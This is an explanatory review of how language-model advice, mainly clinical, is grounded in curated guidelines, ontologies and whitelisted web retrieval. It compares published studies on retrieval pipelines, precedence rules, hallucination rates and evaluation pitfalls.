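# Grounding language-model advice in curated knowledge bases: source labels, precedence rules and the comparison with web retrieval

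## Advice from a language model and where its facts come from

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. *Clinical Decision Support*, a page by the US government office for health information technology (ONC), lists medical examples including computer alerts, order sets for particular conditions, diagnostic support and reference material. ONC says such tools need medical knowledge in a form a computer can use, information about the individual patient, and a system that combines the two in real time.

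Newer tools are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM can answer almost any question fluently, even if nobody has given it facts on the subject. Readers cannot tell from the wording whether a statement comes from a guideline that specialists checked last month, a journal article, a stranger's blog or the model's training.

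Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded certain decision-support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration interprets the criteria for this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One criterion, which the law firm Covington describes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. They can review that basis only if the software shows where its facts came from.

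### Answering from training and answering from text

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it absorbed into its numerical parameters during training and can state without consulting a source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, compares answering from this knowledge to taking a closed-book exam. If a lawyer asks for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court ruling against school segregation, the model generates a year from patterns in its training data. The year will probably be right because the case is so famous. An obscure case may appear rarely or not at all in the data, and the model can then give a plausible but wrong year.

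In the open-book version, a program first looks up the case in a legal database and places the record, which contains the date, in the prompt. The model then writes its answer from that record. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) recounts that Lewis and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to combine the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with a searchable outside store. People can inspect the store and change it without retraining the model.

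*Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for querying the clinical guidelines of NICE, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and compares it with models run without retrieval. The prompts for both tell the model to answer strictly from NICE guidelines, but the program inserts guideline text only into the retrieval prompt. Without that text, the instruction can at most influence what the model recalls, and readers have no passage to check the answer against.

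### Four origins of a fact

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) sorts the sources available to a medical LLM into parametric knowledge, locally curated texts and evidence fetched when a question is asked, for instance by web search. Scholarly literature should be a separate category, because reviewers have usually checked each paper but nobody has reconciled the papers with one another or turned them into advice.

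| Origin | Coverage | Freshness | Checking | Cost of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated knowledge base or ontology | Narrow: only what its editors have entered | As of the last revision, which may be years old | Named people select and check the entries | High and continuous |
| Scholarly literature | Wide on research questions, thin on local rules and practice | New papers every day | Peer review of single papers | Moderate: publishers maintain the papers, but the tool must rank and filter them |
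| Open web | Widest | From today's pages to abandoned ones | No common standard | Low for the store itself, high for filtering |
| Parametric knowledge | Broad, weak on rare and recent matters | Fixed at training | No source to inspect | None until the next model |

Curation makes a knowledge base more reliable, but its contents can be out of date. *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites evidence that about 20% of guideline recommendations are out of date within three years, and notes that guideline developers struggle to keep to their own review schedules. *Updated recommendations* reports a median of 7.2 years between the original and updated versions of nine NICE guidelines first issued between 2003 and 2006. An older review of 17 US guidelines, summarised in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, estimated that about half were outdated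 after 5.8 years. None of these figures comes from a knowledge base built for an LLM, but a knowledge base that copies guidelines also copies any outdated recommendations in them. Keeping guidelines current takes a lot of work. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes NICE's "living" guidelines, whose recommendations staff monitor continuously and revise when new evidence triggers an update.

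*Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI, argues that guidelines exist to set generic professional standards, so an answer grounded in them may be "merely defensible rather than accurate" for the individual patient.

Wang and colleagues put PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, at more than 40 million citations, with over a million added each year. No editorial team can review that many papers for a curated knowledge base, which is the main reason to search the literature directly.

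The open web covers the most topics but offers the least assurance of quality. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 70% of the passages returned by a commercial search engine did not contain the answer. Source quality also matters, at least for weaker models. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), Masanneck, Epping and colleagues put 130 neurology questions to three web-searching models from Perplexity. When the basic model cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a news site or blog, its odds of a higher rating from neurologists halved. The most capable model showed no significant effect.

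Web search can make a model less accurate than no search at all. Wang and colleagues tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, on three sets of medical questions. It scored 87.5% from memory alone, 87.0% with a local collection of medical texts and 83.2% with web search alone. Most of the questions came from exams, which test settled knowledge that the model has probably already learned. On PubMedQA, a set built from research abstracts, the local texts raised the score from 79.4% to 82.0%. The result is therefore stronger evidence against unfiltered retrieval than against retrieval in general.

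Advice that a model gives from memory can be out of date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions in which one option matched the current guideline and another a superseded version. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the superseded one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text than older, much-cited ones. If so, a model's published cutoff date does not reliably indicate which recommendations it can reproduce.

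### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

A curated base can hold plain text, or it can hold facts in a form that a program can reason over. An ontology is a formal description of a field's concepts, called classes, and the relations between them. A small example, adapted from Yang, Chen and Gao (2026), in *OA-RAG*, has two classes, Student and Department, and one relation, "affiliated with". The ontology's builder writes a single rule, that every student is affiliated with at least one department:

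Student ⊑ ∃ affiliatedWith.Department

The symbol ⊑ means that everything in the class on the left also fits the description on the right, and ∃ means "at least one". If a clerk records that Maria is a student, a program called a reasoner can infer that she is affiliated with at least one department, although nobody entered that fact. The reasoner will always draw this conclusion from the rule and the record, whereas an LLM given the same two statements usually will but isn't guaranteed to.

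The rule is part of the ontology, while Maria's record is part of the data. Gajderowicz, Bhardwaj and Fox's *RAG and Ontologies for Information Retrieval*, a review of 20 publications, makes the same distinction. It describes the ontology as the schema and a knowledge graph as a database of linked facts that follows the schema. Medical ontologies such as SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms, apply the same logic to diseases, body parts and procedures.

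If the reasoner cannot infer that Maria is affiliated with the physics department, the result is "not entailed" rather than "false", because the ontology may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues explain this distinction in their prompt to the model. Gajderowicz and colleagues describe a pipeline that wrongly treated an empty query result as evidence that two classes had no members in common. A drug-interaction checker that made the same mistake would treat a missing entry as evidence that two drugs are safe to combine. The review finds that missing concepts and links are a recurring limitation of such systems.

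Some designers use a precedence rule that lets the ontology prevail whenever it disagrees with another source. "Ontology-first" describes such designs but is not an established standard, so the phrase alone is not enough to establish how a product works. Gajderowicz and colleagues use the terms "ontology-driven", "ontology-guided" and "ontology-based", which cover a wide range of techniques.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

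An answer is correct if what it states is true and relevant to the question. It is grounded if the sources supplied to the model support its statements. Retrieval aims for both, but an answer can have one property without the other.

Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, gave an answer that matched its source but was outdated. The tool returned the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that had not itself been overruled. The answer relied on that case's description of an earlier ruling, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found the outdated test there, just as the answer described it.

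A true statement can also carry a citation that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues give the made-up example of a statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is true, but *Miranda* concerns police questioning. The same problem occurs less visibly when a model states a fact from its training that the retrieved passages do not mention. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which evaluates retrieval for modern Greek, treats this as the failure that retrieval systems exist to prevent, and one that testing correctness alone cannot detect. Even when such an answer is right, the reader cannot distinguish it from an unsupported answer that is wrong.

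The meaning of "grounded" varies between fields. Magesh and colleagues use it only for answers based on law that governs the question, while computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it adheres to the documents provided, whatever their quality. The Lexis+ AI answer was grounded by the computer-science definition. An evaluation therefore needs separate scores for faithfulness to the evidence and for correctness. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question answering over company documents, reports both. It also shows a less serious mismatch, in which a response is faithful to its evidence but loses marks for correctness because it covers only part of the answer.

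### From question to checked answer

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which drugs the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity currently recommends. The society revised its guideline between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available, so both old and new versions are still in circulation.

The tool's designers decide which sources it may use before it runs any search. They might limit it to a curated set of guidelines, or allow web search but only on a whitelist of permitted sites. In one arm of their study, Masanneck and colleagues limited the search to the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals.

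Next, in the retrieval step, the program compares the question with stored passages, by shared words or similarity of meaning, and copies the closest matches into the prompt. These matches can be irrelevant. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case by a different judge. They suspect that the word "judge" and a plaintiff named Luther made the text look like a match.

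For the obesity question, the search may well return both the 2018 and the 2024 guideline, and a conflict check should catch the disagreement. *ConflictRAG* (2026) separates contradictions of fact, differences in date and differences of opinion. It would treat this conflict as a difference in date and favour the newer document. CLEAR compares whole answers instead. The model drafts one from memory, one from the local collection and one from the web. If the web answer contradicts the other two, the system accepts it only when credible evidence directly addresses the disagreement. Otherwise it keeps the better-supported answer or runs a narrower search. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, a model without such a step retrieved the right guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attribute mainly to conflicting documents from an additional web search.

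The model then writes the answer, usually with an instruction to use only the supplied text. Even when the prompt contains the right text, the model may not use all of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its responses but carried it over in full in only 77.9%. The paper analysed types of error only for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, whose common errors included leaving out a critical qualifier, misstating the strength of a recommendation and applying it to the wrong group of patients. Our doctor could therefore receive the 2024 drug list without being told which patients it applies to.

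Labelling attaches an origin to each statement. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) presents SCEPTER, a system that derives recommendations from research papers. It links every recommendation to at least one extracted claim, and every claim to at least one publication. It drops any recommendation that lacks these links. OA-RAG adds a grade for how strongly the evidence supports the answer, from "entailed" down to "unrelated", but the model assigns the grade itself.

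Verification compares the finished answer with its sources, using measures of groundedness or human review. *SentryLine* (2026), a question-answering system for cancer care, targets answers drawn from superseded guideline versions. It supplies each answer with a verification report, an evidence panel and notes on where guidance has changed. In the obesity example, verification is the tool's last chance to catch a 2018 recommendation presented as current before the doctor acts on it.

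## Supplying the model with curated text and ontology facts

A model can receive curated material as passages of text or as individual facts. Guidelines usually come as passages because they are long documents written for people. An ontology can supply individual facts because its builders have already divided the knowledge into concepts and relations.

### From a guideline to a prompt

Developers usually start by cleaning the document, because headers, reference numbers and tables often turn into noise when a program extracts the text. *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, which describes a hepatitis C assistant built on GPT-4, reports removing such material by hand and rewriting graphical tables of drug interactions as lists.

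A program then splits the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and insert one at a time. Developers often measure chunks in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used chunks of about 400 tokens for a German guideline on oral cancer. Neighbouring chunks shared 64 tokens so that a sentence near a boundary kept some of its context.

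The position of the cuts matters because a search may return a recommendation without the sentence that says which patients it excludes if a cut falls between them. *Comparative Evaluation of Advanced Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Large Language Models* compared four ways of splitting text on 30 questions about recovery from nose surgery. The best method placed boundaries according to the meaning of the text and added short headings. It led to fully accurate answers for 50% of the questions, while cutting at a fixed length did worst. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* used an anaesthesia textbook and reports successful retrieval for ten out of ten questions when chunks followed the topic and eight out of ten when they had a fixed size. Both tests were small, but fixed-size chunks did worse in each.

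Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The program converts the question in the same way and finds the chunks with the closest vectors. It can therefore match a question about a heart attack to a passage that only mentions myocardial infarction. BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, instead scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. This suits drug names and gene identifiers, where a near match may be the wrong drug or gene.

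Many systems run both searches and merge the results. The two kinds of score are not on the same scale, so the program combines positions in the lists instead. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, presented the usual method:

RRF(d) = Σᵢ 1 / (K + rankᵢ(d))

Here d is a passage, rankᵢ(d) is its position in list i, and K is a constant. *Self-MedRAG* (2026), a medical question-answering system, sets K to 60, as most other systems do. A passage that comes third in both lists then scores 1/63 + 1/63, or about 0.032. One that comes first in keyword search but twentieth in vector search scores 1/61 + 1/80, or about 0.029, so it ranks below the passage that both searches placed third. Developers can also weight the lists. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical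 Notes* (2026) gives keyword search a weight of 0.70 and vector search 0.30, because keyword search worked better on its patient notes.

Merging keyword and vector search may be most useful for building a long list of candidates, which the system then has to sort. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026) tested merging on 3,986 questions from BioASQ, a long-running biomedical question-answering challenge. Keyword search alone found 80.6% of the relevant documents in its top 200 results, vector search about 83%, and the two together 99.3%. But few systems give a model 200 documents to read, and the merged search found only 68.7% in its top ten. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieved ten passages for each of 250 BioASQ questions and saw no benefit from adding keyword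 search. Their overall score was 0.820 with it and 0.822 without.

A reranker sorts the candidate passages. It is usually a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. This takes longer than comparing precomputed vectors, so the system applies it only to the candidates. In Bal and Puhan's test, reranking 30 candidates raised the share of relevant passages in the final ten from 0.809 to 0.852, but lowered the coverage of the information needed for an answer from 0.887 to 0.852. The overall score was only 0.005 higher than with plain vector search. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, wrote and graded the answers, so a difference this small is no reason to choose one method over another.

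Finally, the program copies the best passages into the prompt. Bal and Puhan number the passages and tell the model to use nothing else, to cite a number for each claim, and to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the passages don't contain enough evidence. They also ran the system with no passages. Its relevance score fell to 0.287, from 0.658 to 0.701 with retrieval, probably in part because the model followed the instruction and declined to answer. Its faithfulness score rose to 0.978, higher than with any retrieval method, because there was no text for it to contradict. A high automatic score for groundedness therefore means little if the model had no passages to use.

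### Querying an ontology

OA-RAG, the system from Yang and colleagues that grades how strongly the evidence supports an answer, has a model look up facts in an ontology. The model first tries to answer from the question and its own knowledge. It then writes queries in a simplified form of SPARQL, a standard language for searching linked data.

The program checks that each name in a query matches a name or synonym in the ontology, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. If a name matches several concepts, the program returns all of them for the model to choose from. If it matches none, the program suggests the five closest names and the model tries again.

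The model can make three types of query:

| Query | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DESCRIBE | A concept's record: names, definition, parent and child concepts, stated relations | What does the ontology record about halothane hepatitis? |
| ASK | "Entailed" or "not entailed" | Is halothane the cause of halothane hepatitis? |
| SELECT | Every concept or relation that meets the conditions | Which conditions does halothane cause? |

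The returned facts include asserted facts, which the ontology's builders entered, and facts the reasoner inferred. If the builders enter halothane hepatitis as a kind of drug-induced hepatitis, and drug-induced hepatitis as a kind of liver disease, a SELECT query for liver diseases will also return halothane hepatitis. A concept's record lists relations as the builders stated them, and parent and child concepts as the reasoner inferred them.

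Yang and colleagues give the example of an exam question in which a patient has liver damage five days after an operation under general anaesthetic, and has also had a blood transfusion. The model first attributed the damage to the breakdown of red blood cells after the transfusion. It then looked up halothane hepatitis in SNOMED CT, found the anaesthetic halothane listed as the cause, and switched to the correct answer.

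### Why "not entailed" does not mean "false"

As with Maria and the physics department, "not entailed" may only mean that the ontology is incomplete. This convention is called the open-world assumption. A railway timetable follows the opposite convention. It is meant to be complete, so a train missing from it does not run.

A reasoner can prove a statement false only if a rule excludes it. *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, by Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, uses the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example that declares meat and vegetable toppings to be disjoint, so nothing can be both. A reasoner can use that rule to prove that a topping listed as meat is not a vegetable. OA-RAG's ASK query checks whether a statement follows from the ontology, but not whether its opposite does.

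After a "not entailed" result, OA-RAG's prompt instructs the model to decide using the retrieved records and what it already knows. If no query returns anything useful, the model answers from memory alone, so parametric knowledge enters the answer where the ontology has gaps.

### How much the ontology helps

Yang and colleagues generated 1,500 questions from SNOMED CT and two other large ontologies, which cover genes and food. They tested two small models, Llama-3-8B from 2024 and Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. With OA-RAG, the newer model's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 79.9% on multiple-choice questions, and from 8.3% to 62.0% on open questions, which asked for concepts that met several conditions at once. The best competing method reached 69.2% on the multiple-choice questions and 31.5% on the open ones. Because the questions came from the ontologies, a system that could query those ontologies had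 a built-in advantage.

The advantage depended on how the ontology stored its facts. When Yang and colleagues moved relations out of the formal rules and into written definitions, accuracy on the open questions fell to 23.2%. On six sets of medical questions, most of them from exams, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 84.9% with the ontology and 84.7% with its initial reasoning alone. Here too, the model's training may already have covered most of what the exams tested.

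The system had more trouble finding the right facts than using them. On questions built from the ontologies, it retrieved all the evidence it needed for 61.7% of the multiple-choice ones but only 23.6% of the open ones. The grades that the model gave its own evidence helped predict whether its answers were right. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 94.9% of the answers it graded "entailed", 82.1% of those it graded "supported" and 72.1% of the rest.

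Developers could skip the queries and paste a very small ontology into the prompt whole. Babaei Giglou and colleagues tested this on models from 2024, using 51 questions and the Pizza Ontology, which has 100 classes. They measured how closely each answer resembled a reference answer, which is a looser test than accuracy. Similarity rose from 45.7% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-72B, but fell from 39.7% to 34.7% for the smallest model. The file format also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.4% without the ontology, 55.2% with it in one format, and 39.7% with the same facts in another. SNOMED CT has about 375,000 concepts, far too many to fit in a prompt for any of these models.

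### Retrieving clusters of facts

Many organisations have an ontology but keep most of their facts in documents. In *OG-RAG*, Sharma, Kumar and Li (2025) treat the ontology as a form for an LLM to fill in. In their farming ontology, a crop has growing zones, and each zone has recommended seed varieties and a seeding rate. GPT-4o reads the documents and fills in soybean as the crop, the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh as the zone, JS 335 and JS 95-60 as the varieties, and 60–80 kg per hectare as the seeding rate.

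OG-RAG stores these related facts together as a cluster, which the paper calls a hyperedge. Suppose a farmer asks which soybean seeds are grown in Madhya Pradesh. The program looks for facts whose labels resemble the question, such as "seed variety name", and for facts whose values do, such as "Madhya Pradesh". It picks the cluster that contains the most of these facts, sets aside the facts it has covered, and repeats until it has covered them all or reached a limit. This procedure does not always find the smallest set of clusters, although Sharma and colleagues call it optimal. It does deliver the region, the varieties and the seeding rate to the model together, whereas ordinary chunking might separate them.

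Sharma and colleagues tested OG-RAG with 2024 models on documents about soybean, wheat and news. For soybean, the facts OG-RAG retrieved covered 84% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 54% for RAPTOR, which adds LLM-written summaries of similar chunks, and 22% for ordinary chunk retrieval. On news, OG-RAG and RAPTOR tied at 82%. They report a 40% relative improvement in the correctness of answers. With GPT-4o on soybean, OG-RAG scored 0.48 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.34 for RAPTOR and 0.31 for ordinary retrieval.

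Sixteen people also checked answers against the retrieved material. They rated the support from OG-RAG's facts at 3.46 out of 4, compared with 2.67 for ordinary chunks. They took an average of 44 seconds with OG-RAG's facts and 61 with ordinary chunks, but the margins of error for these times overlapped widely.

Experts reviewed the farming ontology, but GPT-4o extracted the facts. If it assigns a seed variety to the wrong region, the wrong entry looks the same in the store as a correct one. Developers who want a fully curated knowledge base would still need people to check the extracted facts.

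### Looking up patient facts with ordinary code

Clinical advice also depends on the patient's current condition, and similarity search is poor at finding the latest information. A detailed note from last year may match the question better than a short one from yesterday. Medi-Gemma, a wound-care prototype (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary code to find the latest record. The code takes the patient number from the question, finds that patient's rows in a table and selects the most recent visit. It then puts the wound measurements and the last nurse's notes into the prompt, with an instruction that they take priority over retrieved text. The search through older notes covers only that patient's records.

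For questions about groups of patients, such as the average wound size, a Gemma model writes a short program that runs on the table. The arithmetic will be right, but the program can answer the wrong question. A more obvious problem is that Medi-Gemma replaces missing measurements with zero, so an unrecorded pain score looks like no pain, and an unmeasured wound lowers the average size. Quadri and colleagues claim that the design "eliminates semantic context drift", but they checked it on simulated workflows and report no accuracy figures, so the claim remains unproven.

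### Testing the same model with and without retrieval

What retrieval contributes is hard to measure when the systems being compared also use different models. Vollmer and colleagues wrote 50 questions on the German oral-cancer guideline, with reference answers taken from its text, and put them to six systems in October and November 2025. A custom version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline scored 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy, while four models without outside sources scored between 2.54 and 2.86. GPT-5 might have outscored those four even without the guideline.

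In July 2026 they therefore tested five models from 2025, each with and without retrieval. The search merged keyword and vector results, reranked the top 20 and inserted five passages. Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer had no model in the test, compared each answer with the reference. It was not told which model had written the answer or whether that model had used retrieval. It counted an answer as a hallucination if any claim contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or if the answer contained made-up specifics.

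| Model | Hallucination, without → with retrieval | Accuracy (1–5), without → with | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% → 4% | 3.52 → 4.38 | +0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% → 6% | 3.62 → 4.34 | +0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% → 4% | 3.40 → 4.34 | +0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% → 4% | 4.18 → 4.48 | +0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) |
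| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 2% | 4.08 → 4.44 | +0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) |

Overall, hallucination fell from 42% to 4%, with a large drop for every model. Accuracy improved mainly in the three weaker models. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance, although these models also started closer to the maximum score. The pattern was less clear on 25 further questions from the same guideline, where DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral, and GPT-5 gained a statistically significant 0.64.

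Three surgeons also scored the answers, after a program had removed the citations to hide which answers used the guideline. When Vollmer and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, the surgeons guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, so the blinding had failed. Their scores may therefore reflect what they expected of retrieval. They gave the custom GPT 4.78 in this round, up from 3.80 in the first.

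Vollmer and colleagues therefore give the human scores little weight, but they validated the automated judge against the same surgeons, so it could share their bias. A preference for long answers does not explain the result, since answers with retrieval were shorter, averaging 264 words compared with 484 without it. The search logs, which do not depend on anyone's judgement, show that the search worked, with a retrieval recall of 92% for the five inserted passages, but they do not measure whether the answers were better.

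The measured hallucination rate also depends on who evaluates the answers. In the first round, surgeons found hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, while the judge later found them in 36%. The drop under a single judge is therefore more informative than the 42% starting point. The reference answers also come from a guideline dated March 2021, so an answer based on newer evidence could lose marks.

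Vollmer and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the correct section of the guideline, with no search. Its accuracy rose to 4.96 and its hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that some of the remaining errors came from retrieval.

Retrieval was a much bigger source of error in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025). Four models from 2024 answered 85 questions about two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries, and two specialists graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini got 20.0% right without retrieval and 57.6% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 70.6% right, 10.6% wrong and the rest inaccurate.

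Across the four models with retrieval, 40 of the 50 wrong answers came from failures to find the right text. Some of these failures came from confusion between surgery on the neck artery and stenting, another treatment for the same condition. Others came from unreadable tables or from information scattered across the guideline. Only eight wrong answers came from faulty reasoning about suitable text, and none of those were Claude's. A better model would have corrected few of the 50 errors, because in most cases it would still have lacked the necessary information.

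The system used vector search without keyword search or reranking. In a separate test on 384 questions, keyword search put the right chunk in the top five for 82.0% of questions, against 74.7% for the main study's embedding model. The difference was not statistically significant. An LLM had also written each question from the chunk that search was meant to find, so shared wording may have favoured keyword search.

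A review of dementia care appears to show less benefit. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) covered 11 studies and found only one retrieval system, ADQueryAid. In a 2024 study led by Hasan, 20 caregivers gave ADQueryAid 83.8 points for usability and ChatGPT-3.5 72.5. The review concludes that retrieval improved usability without improving accuracy. But ADQueryAid ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT-3.5, so even the gain in usability may not be due to retrieval. The study also relied on a usability questionnaire, which is weak evidence for or against an improvement in accuracy.

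## Choosing which sources the system may search

Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the guideline that the system searched, so the guideline contained every answer. Real users don't know what a collection contains. Designers therefore have to decide which sources the system may search and what it should do when those sources don't contain an answer.

### A curated base and nothing else

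The strictest systems search only a collection that their developers have selected. *KrishokTech* (2026) describes a Bengali advice service for farmers in Bangladesh, which searches about 2,100 passages from two research institutes and the Department of Agricultural Extension. The collection is small and the service covers only six crops, so the developers could build strict checks around it. If a farmer's message names one crop and the photo appears to show another, the program withholds advice on chemicals until the farmer chooses between them. It then removes passages that mention only other crops. Farmers growing a crop the service doesn't cover, such as tomatoes, would get little beyond general guidance, for instance on soil.

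A well-chosen collection can have fewer gaps than it seems to. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and reports whether its collection could answer a Kenyan set of test queries. Seven search methods together found a relevant passage for 96.5% of the queries by a lenient standard and 89.4% by a strict one. For one query, though, the tool's search returned a definition and a study exercise instead of the treatment advice in the same source. The answer was vague because the small model kept to the text it received and did not add specifics from memory.

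Stale content is harder to fix. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) studied a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Its archive holds 742 answers that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. Before a 2026 referendum on resuming accession talks, the researchers put 287 questions to Google's Gemini models, once with the archive and once with open web search. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers. When the archive did not cover a question, the model declined to answer it. The experts rarely objected to a source from the archive, and then only because it was out of date. The comparison put the archive at a disadvantage because the questions came from the 2026 debate, but any curated base will face the same problem if its editors stop work.

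### Whitelisted websites

A whitelist admits whole websites, so nobody has to approve each document and new pages become searchable soon after they appear. But it also admits old or poor pages on those sites.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a whitelist of 1,397 domains for checking claims about Japan, limited to sources that an outside institution had already vetted. It includes the sites of 1,029 companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and 322 domains that Japanese Wikipedia pages on politics, disasters and similar subjects had cited at least twice. The researchers excluded blogging platforms because it is often unclear who wrote a post or who is responsible for it. A list like this establishes who is accountable for a page but not whether they are impartial, so a company's site is still a poor source on the safety of its products, even though it is a good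 one for the name of its chief executive.

Designers can also vary the list by type of question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), a model first works out what the user wants, then writes searches limited to suitable sites, such as NICE and the World Health Organization for guidelines, the British National Formulary for drugs and PubMed for research.

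The search program has to enforce the list of trusted domains. When Einarsson and colleagues put such a list in the prompt and asked the model to prefer those domains, the share of citations going to them rose only from 12% to 21%.

#### The neurology study

The most direct test of whitelisting is a neurology study by Masanneck and colleagues, which used 130 questions based on guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half asked for facts, and half described a patient and required the model to apply several recommendations. In March 2025 they asked three Perplexity models each question four times with open web search, then four times with the search limited to AAN sites. They also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature. Two neurologists rated each of the 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without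 knowing which system had written it, and a third settled their disagreements.

| System | Correct, open web | Correct, whitelisted | Change in mean rating, 0–2 scale (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| OpenEvidence (own index) | – | 82.5% | – |

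Whitelisting brought Sonar, the basic model, almost level with Sonar-Pro on the open web. It also cut Sonar's wrong answers, which had been 11.7% of the total, by about a third. Wrong answers are the most likely to harm a patient, and the two stronger models gave almost as many of them as before. Most of these models' gain therefore came from inaccurate answers becoming correct, which is still useful.

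The types of source that a model cited also predicted its ratings, though less so for the stronger models. Sonar's odds of a higher rating were half as high when it cited a nonprofessional source (odds ratio 0.50) and about twice as high when it cited an AAN source (2.18). Sonar-Pro's odds were nearly seven times as high when it cited an AAN source (6.85), but there was no significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro. These are correlations, and questions for which the search easily finds a guideline may also be easier to answer.

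The study's main weakness is that Masanneck and colleagues wrote the questions from guidelines that the AAN publishes on the whitelisted sites, so the whitelist directed the search to the answers. A doctor with a new question does not know in advance which site has the answer. The researchers reply that they had partly paraphrased the guidelines, that no system came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a broader index. The last point is weak because OpenEvidence scored about the same as the two stronger models on the open web and below both of them with the whitelist, as one would expect if the match between questions and sites mattered. OpenEvidence may also run on a different model, so the comparison is inconclusive. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to keep the AAN questions but whitelist European guidelines.

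In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) found that Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device with a curated medical database, answered 76.2% of these questions correctly, significantly fewer than Sonar-Reasoning-Pro with whitelisted sources. Prof. Valmed also refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death.

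### A licensed index of literature

Research papers cover more questions than guidelines do, but many are behind paywalls. A tool that searches only free pages can therefore miss much of a field without any sign that something is missing.

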